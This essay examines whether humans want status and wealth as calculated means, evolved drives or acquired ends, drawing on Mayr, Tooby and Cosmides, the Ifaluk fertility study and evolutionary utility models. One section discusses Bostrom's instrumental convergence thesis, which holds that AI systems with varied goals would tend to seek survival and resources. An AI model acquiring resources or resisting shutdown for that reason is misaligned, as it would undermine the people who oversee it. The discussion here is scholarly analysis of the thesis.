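# Adaptation-Executers and Fitness-Maximizers: Why Humans Want Status and Wealth

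## Three explanations of why people want status and wealth

The human taste for sugar and fat is a common example of a desire that no longer serves the function it evolved for. Calories were often scarce for early humans. Those who liked ripe fruit and fatty meat ate more of both, survived lean seasons more often and left more surviving children, who inherited the liking. In rich countries calories are now cheap, but the taste has changed little, so many people eat more sweet and fried food than is good for them, and some become ill.

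People eat ice cream because they want it, rarely thinking about calories and almost never about descendants. Humans have the taste because it once helped them reproduce, but that isn't one of the eater's reasons.

Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, have asked whether the desires for status and wealth work in the same way. Some people compete for rank that brings them no visible benefit, and some keep earning when they already own more than they could spend. A more ordinary explanation is that money and a good name are useful, and a person with no inherited interest in either could work that out. Or people might pick up these desires from the lives they lead, as they pick up a taste in music.

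### Natural selection and two kinds of cause

Individuals in any population differ, and offspring inherit some of the differences. An inherited difference becomes more common if it causes individuals who have it to leave more surviving offspring. Over many generations this process, called natural selection, builds mechanisms such as eyes, reflexes and tastes.

Biologists measure reproductive success as inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. A gene that inclines its bearer to help a relative can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread when the sibling gains more than two offspring for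 each one the helper gives up. First cousins have a relatedness of one eighth, so a cousin must gain more than eight. Status and wealth can also increase inclusive fitness through relatives, as when a childless man's good name helps his sister's children to marry well.

None of this requires anyone to aim at fitness. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argued that organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation-executer acts on mechanisms that past selection built, while a fitness-maximizer would act in its present circumstances to leave as many copies of its genes as possible.

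Behind that argument is an older distinction between kinds of cause. The biologist Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers and thought all of them legitimate:

- The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter.
- Its species has acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals from the environment. The screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays all year.
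- The hours of daylight had dropped below the level at which the bird becomes ready to migrate.
- A cold air mass passed over the area that day.

Mayr called the last two causes proximate, meaning that they act immediately on the individual, and the first two ultimate, meaning that they explain how the species came to have such a response. A complete account needs both kinds. He thought that many heated disputes in biology came from people answering different questions. For example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb replied that thyroid extract makes the legs grow at any age, even in tadpoles too young to leave the water. Both statements can be true. Fifty years later, *Cause and effect in biology revisited* described Mayr's account as still widely accepted and as having had both good and bad effects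 on biology.

In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four problems: what causes a behaviour when it occurs, how it develops over the individual's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. In Mayr's terms, the first two are proximate and the last two are ultimate. Tinbergen's separation of present cause from development is useful here because two people who want status in the same way today might have developed that desire differently.

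If high-ranking ancestors did leave more children, that would be an ultimate explanation of some trait in modern people, but we would still not know which trait. It could be a pleasure in being admired, a general talent for spotting what is useful, or a readiness to value whatever one's neighbours value. Why people want status and wealth is therefore mostly a proximate question, and even good evidence about reproduction cannot settle it alone.

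### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it believes this will lead to something else it wants. For a commuter running for a train, catching it is an instrumental goal, and she would stop running if she heard that the office was closed. This suggests that we can test whether a goal is instrumental by removing the further benefit, making sure the person knows it is gone, and seeing whether they still want the goal. The test is harder to run on status and wealth because both lead to so many other benefits that it is difficult to remove all of them at once.

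A drive here means an evolved motive that makes an outcome rewarding without any calculation of its uses. Hunger is the usual example. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) warned against using the word for instrumental goals. Nearly everyone in a modern society has reason to file a tax return, because not filing causes trouble that interferes with most other aims, but we would not say that people have a drive to file one.

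The distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations is easy to confuse with the distinction between final and instrumental goals. Food helped human ancestors reproduce, but it does not follow that people want food as a means to reproduction. Wanting something as a means requires a plan in which it serves some further goal, and natural selection does not plan. Mayr insisted that an individual's behaviour can be purposive but natural selection cannot. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that where evolved mechanisms do work by seeking goals, the goals are probably immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting one's infant. Each of these can be a final goal, wanted for its own sake, however the desire for it evolved.

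### Status, power and wealth

Everyday speech often treats these as one thing. They are separable, and the explanation of one desire may fail for another.

Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. It exists only in their attitudes, and they can withdraw it. Power is control over resources or over what others do, whether or not they like it. (In writing about AI, "power" usually has a broader meaning, the ability to bring about many different outcomes.) Wealth is a stock of goods or claims on goods that its owner can keep and later use, exchange or pass on.

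A village healer may have great status with little property and no authority over anyone. A customs officer can have considerable power over travellers who do not respect him. Someone who wins a lottery becomes wealthy overnight but at first has much the same standing among the neighbours as before.

People use each of the three to get the others. They spend money on display and on elections, and they use a good reputation to borrow money. Their motives are therefore hard to infer from their behaviour. A merchant who works late may want the money, the standing it brings, or a say in how the town is run. Wealth, unlike status, also requires goods worth keeping. A group that moves camp every few weeks and eats its food before it spoils can accumulate little wealth, but its members can still admire their best hunter.

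### Instrumental convergence and the human example

Why people seek wealth has become a point of dispute in AI theory because of a thesis that Bostrom named instrumental convergence. It states that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. Survival and resources are two such means, since both improve an agent's chance of achieving almost any goal. If so, many sufficiently intelligent agents are likely to seek them, including AI systems whose final goals are nothing like human ones.

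In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means.

Humans are an obvious test case for the thesis, and both sides can cite them. A supporter can point out that missionaries, scientists and gangsters want very different things but all raise money and cultivate influence, roughly as the thesis predicts. A sceptic can answer that people seek status and wealth because natural selection made both rewarding to a competitive social primate, and that a machine without such ancestors would not want them.

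Bostrom accepts much of the sceptic's premise but rejects the inference that an artificial mind facing no social competition would be content with modest resources. He observes that people usually acquire far more than their basic biological needs require, and he attributes much of this to social concerns such as gaining status, mates, friends and influence. He also holds that an artificial mind need not care intrinsically about reputation or any other typical concern of an evolved creature. But he thinks the worth of resources depends on what an agent can do with them, and that an agent with advanced technology could use enormous quantities for almost any goal.

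His argument therefore does not depend on human psychology, and it would still hold if human greed turned out to be entirely a drive. But the human example would then lose most of its value as direct evidence for the thesis, because people would seek wealth whether or not they saw what it was good for. If people seek wealth because they have reasoned that it is useful, the example is an instance of what the thesis describes.

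### The three explanations and what they predict

One explanation is **calculation**. People want status and wealth because they believe these lead to other things they want, such as safety, comfort, a spouse, or an education for their children. In this account, evolution supplied the ability to reason and presumably some of the final goals, but not a specific desire for status or wealth.

The drive explanation is that natural selection made status and wealth rewarding in themselves, as it did sweetness. They helped our ancestors reproduce, but a person can want them without knowing that. If this explanation is right, people should keep wanting status and wealth even where these no longer help them reproduce, because the desire doesn't depend on whether they do.

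**Acquired end.** People come to want status and wealth for their own sake during their lives. A child finds that praise goes with affection, or that coins go with sweets, and in time wants the praise or the coins themselves. The psychologist Gordon Allport called a motive functionally autonomous when it persists after the need it first served has gone. Final goals can also appear in adulthood. Bostrom gives the example of someone who does not particularly like children but decides to have one, correctly expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

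The three accounts make different predictions in four situations.

| Situation | Calculation | Drive | Acquired end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status buys nothing | People who understand this stop paying for it | People still pay for it | People still pay for it, and how much depends on their past experience |
| Wealth exceeds any possible use | The pursuit stops | The pursuit can continue, unless the drive has a built-in stopping point | The pursuit continues, mainly in people whose lives tied money to reward |
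| Researchers test children | The desire appears once a child grasps what the good is for | The desire appears without teaching, and in much the same form across societies | The desire appears after relevant experience and follows what nearby adults reward |
| A society offers nothing to store | Nobody tries to accumulate, and people begin as soon as storing pays | The desire is present but has no outlet, and shows itself soon after storable goods arrive | The desire for wealth does not form, and takes time to form after such goods arrive |

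The first two situations mainly help distinguish calculation from the other two explanations. They do little to distinguish a drive from an acquired end, because in both explanations adults want status or wealth for its own sake. Children and societies without storage are more informative about that difference.

Each test has a weakness. It is hard to set up a case in which status brings no other benefit, and a sensible person who is unsure of the future may keep up a reputation in case it becomes useful. It is also hard to show that wealth exceeds "any possible use", because a rich man who goes on earning may be planning for his heirs or for a foundation. Bostrom counts altruistic projects and expensive non-social ones among the reasons people accumulate wealth, though he thinks they are less common than social reasons.

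The age at which a motive appears in children does not settle whether it evolved. Tooby and Cosmides pointed out that teeth and breasts are absent at birth but still belong to the inherited design, so a motive that first appears at twelve could also be evolved. Early appearance is not decisive either, because infants begin learning immediately. Studying a society with nothing to store can help test explanations of why people want wealth, but hardly helps with status, which people can seek anywhere.

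The three accounts can also be true together. One person may want a promotion for both the salary and the title. Status might be a drive while wealth is a calculated means of getting it, which is close to how Bostrom describes much human accumulation. Selection may also have fixed only part of the desire and left the rest to experience. Mayr described inherited programs as partly rigid and partly open, and compared two birds. A young cowbird, raised in the nest of a sparrow or a warbler, inherits the object of its attachment. Once independent, it seeks out other cowbirds, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose inherits only a readiness to become attached, so it follows the first suitable moving object it meets and treats it as a parent. A human desire for status could resemble either case. People might inherit a liking for deference itself, or a readiness to want whatever earns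 approval in the group where they grow up, such as cattle in one place and learning in another.

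## The dispute over whether people pursue fitness or run inherited mechanisms

A fourth possibility, besides calculation, drive and acquired end, is that people want status and wealth as a means to leaving descendants. Few people would give that as their reason, but the aim could be unconscious. In the 1970s and 1980s, some anthropologists and biologists studied human behaviour on roughly this assumption. Two of them, Crook and Crook, studied marriage in Tibet and expected to find people "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, quoted that phrase as an example of what he thought was wrong with the whole approach.

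### Why selection would not make fitness a goal

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that selection going on today cannot adjust what a living person does. People get their genes at conception, before they have met most of the conditions they will live in, and current selection changes which genes later generations carry. They made the same point in their 1992 essay, writing that selection cannot "see" an individual in a specific situation.

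Selection can therefore affect behaviour only through inherited mechanisms, which respond to whatever the individual encounters. The resulting behaviour will usually still help reproduction if present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that affect the mechanism, but otherwise it may be useless or harmful.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximizers would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what inherited preference for salt, if any, makes her reach for it. Such a preference could explain her behavior even if the salt is bad for her. They would also ask how the preference matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 12,000 years ago.

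In a second, more telling example, the mechanism works against the person's reproductive interests. In Israeli kibbutzim, or communal settlements, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explained this by a mechanism that uses close contact in the first years of life as a cue to relatedness and dampens sexual interest accordingly. The mechanism was useful among hunter-gatherers because a child's constant companions were often siblings, and inbreeding produced less healthy offspring. In the kibbutz it turned people away from suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides thought a researcher who insisted on a present benefit could always invent one, for example that strangers might make better mates because they are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy.

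Tooby and Cosmides held that evolved goals are immediate ones and, as the last step of the argument, that "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Symons made the same claim, comparing a mind with only that goal to a chess program whose single rule is "win", an analogy he took from the anthropologist Paul Turke, one of his opponents. Such a program could not choose a move, because the rule does not specify what makes a position good. Likewise, a person instructed only to leave many descendants could not decide what to eat or whom to trust.

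This seems right, but it doesn't show that fitness could not be one goal among many. A chess program contains a definition of winning, among much else. Someone who has studied biology could also decide to have as many descendants as possible and then work out how. There are formal reasons to think that selection would favour more immediate goals anyway. People also show little sign of pursuing fitness, since in rich countries many couples who could support six children choose to have one or two.

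### Explaining behaviour by its present effects

Tooby and Cosmides called the opposing approach the correspondence programme, because its practitioners look for a match between what people do now and what increases their fitness now. They also cautioned that almost everyone in the field used both sets of ideas at some point, so the two approaches did not divide researchers into disciplined camps.

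The approach had a respectable motive, since researchers can count the children of living people but not those of people who died 50,000 years ago. The biologist Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, wrote in 1987 that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was "very weak methodologically". Robin Dunbar, who studied primate behaviour, argued in 1988 that sociobiology deals with how behaviour affects the spread of genes, and that reading this as a claim that genes control behaviour was a serious mistake. He thought the variety of human and animal societies came from applying one underlying rule, perhaps "rear as many offspring as you can", in different circumstances.

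Tooby and Cosmides replied to Hughes that living bodies are records of the past, since eyes are evidence that there was light and immune systems are evidence that there was disease. They compared measuring selection today to studying the sediments of the Grand Canyon by checking which way the wind is blowing, which explains the top 0.02 millimetres and may mislead us about the other 3,000 metres.

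The correspondence programme's prediction about status and wealth came from the anthropologist William Irons. He proposed in 1979 that if people strive for the goals their culture sets, reaching those goals should promote reproduction, so the people who succeed most by local standards should have the most children. Turke and Betzig (1985), in *Those Who Can Do*, tested this on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll of about half a square mile with 446 inhabitants. Most households got cash only by selling copra (dried coconut), which brought in $10 to $30 a month. Thirteen men had full-time salaried jobs, mostly as schoolteachers, at $1 to $3 an hour. Chiefs had no salaries but received some tribute and extra fish, and were served first at feasts.

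Turke and Betzig calculated the average number of children men in each group fathered in each five-year age span from 16 to 50, then added the averages together.

| Men on Ifaluk | Estimated children fathered by age 50 |
|---|---|
| Full-time salaried men | 11.10 |
| All men with a present or past salary | 7.99 |
| Chiefs, their likely successors and their advisers | 5.63 |
| Chiefs alone | 3.30 |
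| Men with neither salary nor chiefly status | 4.05 |
| All men | 5.35 |

The figure of 11.10 is shaky because above the age of 35 it rests on a single man, but salaried men were also well ahead at younger ages. Turke and Betzig found that nearly all the salaried men had started work before, or just after, their first child was born, which is evidence against the possibility that the island gave jobs to men because they had large families.

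The chiefs did not fit the prediction. Turke and Betzig suspected that venereal disease had made some of them sterile. One chief had no children in more than 40 years of marriage to three successive wives, and two others had one child each while young and none later. Excluding the suspected cases raises the chiefs' average to 6.0. The suspicion is reasonable, but dropping the men with the fewest children raises any group's average, and there were only seven chiefs.

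The result for wealth also holds beyond Ifaluk. Nettle and Pollet (2008) reported a consistent finding from many societies that wealthier people, especially wealthier men, have more children. They wrote that anthropologists and historians had concluded from this that men strive for wealth and status "in order to convert these achievements into reproductive success".

The words "in order to" could describe either an ultimate cause or a plan, and the Ifaluk figures fit both. Full-time salaried men became fathers at about 22 on average, roughly three years earlier than other men, and their wives also started having children early. Turke and Betzig thought that better food for mothers and earlier weaning might also have shortened the gaps between births. All of this would happen if men liked having money, women preferred men who had it, and nobody thought about descendants. It would also happen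 if men wanted the salary only for the tinned food and kerosene lamps it bought.

Turke and Betzig opened their paper with an anthropologist who had come to see how people on an island spent their time. A 30-year-old islander told him that most of them spent it trying to make babies. Even if he meant it, wanting babies is a proximate goal. A fitness-maximizer would also care about nieces and grandchildren, and would forgo having a baby now if that meant more surviving descendants later.

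### What counts of children reveal about motives

Symons did not dispute that such counts could be accurate, but he argued that they teach us very little about the mind. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but no one would study vision by comparing the two groups' family sizes. An adaptation can even correlate with having fewer offspring. If fever helps mammals fight infection, feverish animals may still have fewer offspring than others, because the others were never ill.

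His most vivid case is smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa who had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. The anthropologist Robert Bailey reported in 1985 that about half the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. He had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, just to get enough tobacco and cannabis to last 12 hours. Heavy smokers passed up many chances to earn food and goods. Male smokers tended to have less wealth, and men with less wealth had more trouble getting wives.

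Someone who holds that people's current behavior is adaptive has to look for a hidden benefit in smoking. Symons saw no puzzle, because he had no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive. The drugs people smoke act on brain systems that evolved without them, and studying how they do so might teach us about those systems.

Napoleon Chagnon found that Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had killed had more children than men of the same age who had not. Turke took this as evidence that striving for a fierce reputation is an adaptation that men express where it benefits them. Symons pointed out that Chagnon had measured killing, not reputation. More importantly, he argued that if the correlation had been zero, Chagnon would not have concluded that people do not copy successful people or seek what their culture values. Because a zero correlation would not have counted against these theories of motivation,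 the correlation Chagnon found gives them little support.

I think this objection succeeds against any direct inference from fertility to motives. The counts can still serve as indirect evidence, as Symons allowed. He thought Chagnon's data, together with other records, were evidence that humans evolved in conditions where violence between groups was normal and violent men were not mainly losers or misfits. Similarly, the Ifaluk data make it more plausible that ancestral men with more resources also had more children, though we could not tell from that which trait selection favoured.

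### Alexander's reply

In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), Alexander defended studying behaviour before mechanisms. He argued that selection affects a mechanism only through the behaviour it produces, and that researchers usually cannot observe psychological mechanisms directly. They have to watch what people do in different situations, judge what the behaviour achieves, and infer the mechanisms from that. Darwin, for example, knew nothing about genes when he explained how sterile castes of insects could evolve. Alexander also complained that Symons insisted on the importance of mechanisms but had not described one.

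Symons and Alexander disagreed most sharply over Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands. Crook and Crook had found that it increased reproductive success in certain conditions. Symons replied that those conditions included landlords, monasteries and taxation, none of which had existed long enough for selection to produce adaptations to them. Alexander answered that selection had favoured genes for weighing costs and benefits, not for polyandry itself, and that people who weigh them well will marry polyandrously where the benefits outweigh the costs.

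Alexander illustrated this with his father, a farmer who read agricultural magazines and university circulars and adopted several practices new to his neighbourhood, such as planting along the contours of hills. The neighbours watched and decided whether to copy him. One of the innovations, growing black locust trees for fence posts, failed about a decade later because of a plague of beetles. Nobody has genes for contour planting, but Alexander thought it fair to predict that people with an evolved ability to judge such innovations would, on average, choose ones that helped them reproduce.

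Alexander was much closer to his critics about what people have in mind than the exchange suggests. He wrote that the goals people seek may be only distant correlates of reproductive success. Status, for example, may go with power, power with wealth, and wealth with the resources needed for reproduction. People may not consciously want to reproduce, he wrote, and may vehemently deny that reproduction is a goal. He added that claims about adaptive flexibility always carry the qualification "in the environments of history". In a 1979 passage reprinted in *The Evolution of Human Behavior*, he urged people to find out what their genes have been doing and then decide how far to go along with it, advice that would make little sense if fitness were already their goal. Others hedged in the same way. *Food Sharing on Ifaluk*, for example, rests on the assumption that shared food contributed to fitness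 "currently and/or historically".

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how general the inherited mechanisms are. Tooby, Cosmides and Symons expected many specialised mechanisms. Alexander gave much more weight to a flexible ability to imagine outcomes, imitate other people's successes and avoid their failures.

Alexander's version has an important gap. To imitate success, people have to recognise it, and they can't see a man's lifetime reproductive success in time to copy him, the way neighbours could see how a crop had done. They need some visible sign, and rank and possessions are obvious candidates. Alexander himself described people as imitating success in their efforts to gain power through wealth and rank. If the ability works this way, it depends on people already treating wealth and rank as success, and the theory still has to explain why they do.

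### Whether "executer" and "maximizer" are alternatives

Some critics argue that organisms can be both adaptation-executers and fitness-maximizers. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, but doing so led it to choose the moves that reached the highest-scoring positions it could find. It can therefore be described both by how it worked and by what it achieved. On this view, organisms likewise maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations. When they do something useless in an unfamiliar environment, they are still aiming to maximize fitness, but their expectations are wrong.

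The critics are right that an organism could be both an adaptation-executer and a fitness-maximizer, if one of its adaptations were a device that estimated fitness and picked the option with the highest estimate. But whether people have such a device is a question of fact. Deep Blue maximized a score that its engineers had built from features of the board, such as which pieces each side had left. Under the ordinary rules, a high score correlates with winning. In a variant of chess where the first player to lose all their pieces wins, the same program would have kept protecting its queen, maximizing its score while losing the game.

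Mistaken expectations don't explain the human cases either. A person drops a mistaken expectation when someone corrects it. But people who use contraception know that it reduces the number of children they have, and adults who shared a kibbutz nursery know that they are not brother and sister. It is hard to say that either group is pursuing fitness and failing by mistake. If "expected fitness" is defined as whatever quantity a brain pursues, everyone maximizes it by definition, but we would still have to find out what that quantity is.

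Tooby and Cosmides thought people were confusing natural selection, which looks a little like goal-seeking because it involves feedback, with the brain mechanisms that really do seek goals. This makes it easy to attribute evolution's "goal" to the organism. They did not object to the language itself. Physicists can harmlessly say that a muon "wants" to decay, as long as they don't take it literally.

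### When biologists may treat an organism as an agent

Human behavioural ecology, the field that grew out of the correspondence programme, mostly uses fitness-maximizing as a working assumption about outcomes. A researcher assumes that hunters tend to do whatever increases their fitness, works out which animals they should pursue or ignore, and compares this prediction with what they bring home. The comparison doesn't show what the hunters are thinking. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that fitness-maximizing could be useful as a thought experiment or heuristic, but objected to treating it as a fact about organisms.

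The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify the assumption mathematically. In his models, once selection has no further change to make, each individual acts as if it had chosen the available option with the highest inclusive fitness. This result links behaviour to gene frequencies and does not depend on what any individual wants. It also concerns designs that selection has finished shaping for their environment. Symons cites Grafen for the related point that fitness is the average number of offspring that a given design of animal produces. Luck can make a particular animal's family larger or smaller than that average.

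In a 2018 book, the philosopher Samir Okasha argued that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only when it has "unity of purpose," meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Conflict among an organism's genes can destroy this unity. Tooby and Cosmides explained in a footnote that such conflict arises because, in sexual species, different sets of genes can reach the next generation by different routes. Genes in the mitochondria, for example, normally pass only through mothers, so they would spread faster in a body that produced more daughters at the expense of sons, while most other genes would not. No single way of behaving is then best for all the genes, and "the organism's fitness" has no single meaning.

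Many traits are unaffected by such conflicts, and the idealisation can work well for them. Behavioural ecologists can reasonably defend using it to study foragers whose lives resemble their ancestors' in the relevant ways. It is much harder to defend for people with salaries and bank accounts, and the pursuit of wealth that needs explaining is mainly theirs.

### Which goals people do have

Both sides therefore came to agree that people do not consciously aim at fitness, and the kibbutz and contraception cases make it unlikely that they do so unconsciously. Status and wealth could still be either final or instrumental goals. A chess program gives points for a rook because an engineer programmed it to, but it moves a knight to a particular square because its search found that this wins a rook a few moves later.

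Evolutionary psychologists had not settled which of these status and wealth resemble. In 1979 Symons listed seeking "sensual pleasures, self-esteem, and status" among the basic adaptations that he thought informed most human social life. In 1990 he called that passage literary description and said he had never meant it as a testable hypothesis. He held that a proper hypothesis must specify what information the mechanism responds to, and that this information must have been available in the environment long enough to affect selection.

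Status could probably meet this condition, since people have long been able to notice who listens to them and who gives way. Wealth fits less easily, because Tooby and Cosmides ruled out any description of an adaptation that mentions things absent from the ancestral environment, such as coins, salaries and title deeds. If people have an evolved desire that money satisfies, it must be a desire for something older, such as stored food, fine objects, or the good opinion of others.

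## Mathematical models of why selection makes means into ends

A woman who wanted only descendants, and who understood the world well, would eat when eating helped her have them and stop when it didn't. She would not need to like food. Liking it could even do harm, because she would sometimes eat when she would do better to look for a safer camp. Yet people enjoy food, and most enjoy sex without any thought of children. Several economists and computer scientists have built models to find out when selection would favour wanting a means for its own sake.

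Economists describe motives with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much the individual wants it. The individual picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely the individual thinks each outcome is. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why human utility functions include anything besides successful descendants. They answer that people misjudge how their acts affect reproduction, and that liking certain acts can correct for these mistakes.

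### A choice made on imperfect information

In the model, an individual can accept or reject an option. The usual example is a chance to eat, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Accepting leads to success with probability *p*, and rejecting with probability *q*. Both vary from one occasion to the next. For example, passing up food is riskier in a drought, and taking it is riskier when a rival guards it. The variation matters because if *p* and *q* were fixed, selection could simply make the better act pleasant.

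The individual cannot observe *p* and *q* directly. It receives a noisy signal about each and turns the signals into estimates, *p′* and *q′*. The crucial assumption is that it uses the same rule for both. A perfect reasoner would give less weight to an unreliable kind of signal, but to do so it would have to know how reliable each kind had been over many generations.

Samuelson and Swinkels think selection cannot supply much knowledge of that sort. Mutations can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker. They are far less able to produce a person born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and that the figure depends on the partner's age and health. People can't learn such things fast enough either, since a famine may follow many generations of plenty. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that the real mind surely has more than one rule, but they think it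 has far fewer rules than there are situations people face.

Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Accepting the option to eat adds a utility of *y*, whatever happens afterwards. If *y* is zero, the individual wants to eat only as a means to success. If *y* is positive, eating is also a final goal. If *y* is negative, the individual has a built-in aversion to eating.

### When selection favours a liking for the act itself

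An individual who accepts expects a utility of *p′*(1 + *y*) + (1 − *p′*)*y*, which simplifies to *p′* + *y*. One who rejects expects *q′*. So the individual accepts when *p′* + *y* is greater than *q′*. Let *d* be the estimated advantage of accepting, *p′* − *q′*, and *D* the true advantage, *p* − *q*. The individual then accepts whenever *d* is greater than −*y*, but would maximize success by accepting whenever *D* is greater than zero.

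A small change in *y* affects only those occasions on which the individual is almost indifferent, where *d* is close to −*y*. Suppose that accepting would, on average, have been the better choice on those occasions. A mutant with a slightly higher *y* accepts more of them, succeeds more often and leaves more offspring. If rejecting would have been better, mutants with a slightly lower *y* do best. Selection stops changing *y* only when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average at the point of indifference:

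E[*D* | *d* = −*y*] = 0

The left side is the average true advantage when the individual estimates it at −*y*. The derivation assumes that this average never falls as the estimate rises, so small mutations alone can lead to the best value of *y*.

Now suppose an individual interprets its signals correctly, so that whenever it estimates the advantage at some amount, the true advantage averages that amount. When its estimate is zero, the true average is also zero, so the equation holds with *y* = 0. This individual still makes mistakes because its signals are noisy, but no liking or aversion would reduce them, so it should want only success.

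For an individual who interprets signals wrongly, zero is the best value of *y* only by coincidence. Samuelson and Swinkels give a case in which *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the individual sees it exactly. The chance of success from rejecting, *q*, is always one third, but the individual's signal about it is noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best policy is to accept whenever *p* exceeds one third. An individual with one rule for all signals instead treats the noise as the true value of *q*. When it thinks the two options are equal, *p* averages one half and *q* is one third, so accepting is better by one sixth. Selection therefore raises *y* to one third. Some other rules for reading signals would make zero the best value in this case, but each would do so for only one value of *q*, and people face many kinds of choice.

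### An example with social rank

As an invented example, suppose high rank raises a man's chance of success by 0.07, partly because other people feed him when he is ill. Competing for rank is dangerous and takes time, which lowers his chance by an amount *c* that varies by occasion. He estimates *c* correctly but foresees only 0.03 of the 0.07 increase.

The true advantage of competing is 0.07 − *c*, but he estimates it at 0.03 − *c*, which is always 0.04 too low. Without a liking for rank, he competes only when the cost *c* is below 0.03, and passes up worthwhile contests where *c* is between 0.03 and 0.07. If selection gives rank itself a utility of 0.04, he competes whenever *c* is below 0.07, which is exactly when the true advantage is positive.

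The built-in utility of rank should cover only the part of the benefit that he doesn't already take into account. Rank is worth 0.07 and he foresees 0.03 of that, so the built-in utility should be 0.04. If it were the full 0.07, he would add it to the 0.03 and give up as much as 0.10 to compete for rank, losing on balance whenever he gave up more than 0.07.

This man wants rank both as a means and as an end, so the calculation and drive explanations are each partly true of him. If he became convinced that rank no longer brought any other benefit, he would still accept a loss of up to 0.04 to get it.

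In the example, he is wrong by the same amount every time. When the size of the mistake varies, the best value of *y* depends on his mistake when he is undecided, which can differ greatly from his average mistake. Suppose his estimates, *d*, exaggerate the differences between contests, so that the true advantage averages 0.04 + 0.5*d*. If his typical estimate is 0.20, the true advantage averages 0.14, so he typically overrates competing by 0.06. An aversion to rank would offset that error but would not improve his decisions in those typical contests, because he already enters them and is right to. His decisions go wrong in the doubtful contests, where he underrates competing. The true advantage averages zero when his estimate is −0.08, so the best value of *y* is a liking of 0.08. Evidence that people usually overestimate what status will do for them would therefore not rule out selection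 for a desire for status.

In general, if the true advantage averages *a* + *bd*, the best value of *y* is *a*/*b*. A large *a* means the act is usually a good idea, and a small *b* means the individual's opinion about the particular case is nearly worthless. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking has both a large *a* and a small *b*. People can decide not to blink, but they give in to the urge within seconds, presumably because their ancestors hardly ever had a good reason to hold out.

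### Better foresight and changed conditions

Better foresight reduces the need for a built-in desire for rank. If the man in the example learns to foresee 0.05 of the 0.07, the best value of *y* falls to 0.02. If he foresees all of it, *y* should be zero and he should value rank only as a means. If he overestimates it at 0.09, selection favours an aversion of 0.02.

In more complicated cases the need for built-in utility may not disappear. Samuelson and Swinkels consider an individual whose signals about both options are useless, although accepting is usually better. The best *y* is then at least 1, which makes the individual accept every time. As the signal about accepting improves, the best *y* falls, but only to two thirds, because the signal about rejecting is still useless. They also construct an exception to the pattern, in which the individual needs no built-in utility where its information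 is relatively poor and an aversion where its information is better.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, simulated the model on a 41-by-41 grid. Agents passed on *y* and their estimates to their offspring, with small mutations. In one set of runs, the agents started out underestimating the chance of success from accepting. The average *y* reached 0.876 if the estimates could never improve, 0.838 if they could evolve only after the first 150 of 501 time steps, and 0.630 if they could evolve from the start.

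The direction agrees with the theory, but the sizes do not test it well. When the estimates were accurate from the start and could not change, *y* still averaged 0.737, although the formula might suggest zero. A likely reason is that the probabilities stayed fixed throughout each run. Once a desire is strong enough to produce the same choice every time, making it stronger does not lower fitness, so selection does not keep it small.

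Korb and Brumley also argue that animals acted on feelings long before any of them could predict much, because feelings need neither memory nor learning. They acknowledge that this is speculative. But if human ancestors already liked rank when their foresight began to improve, the liking might have outlasted much of the need for it. How long it lasted would depend on how often it led them into contests that did them more harm than good.

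Foresight includes what people can learn from experience. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why many people fear snakes, even ones they know to be harmless, while few fear mushrooms. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of the people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns to avoid it. Someone who crosses the swamp gets no warning before the fatal bite, so a fear that persists despite reassurance is useful there. Loss of standing might resemble the swamp, because a man could neglect his reputation for years without noticing any harm until a famine came and nobody fed him.

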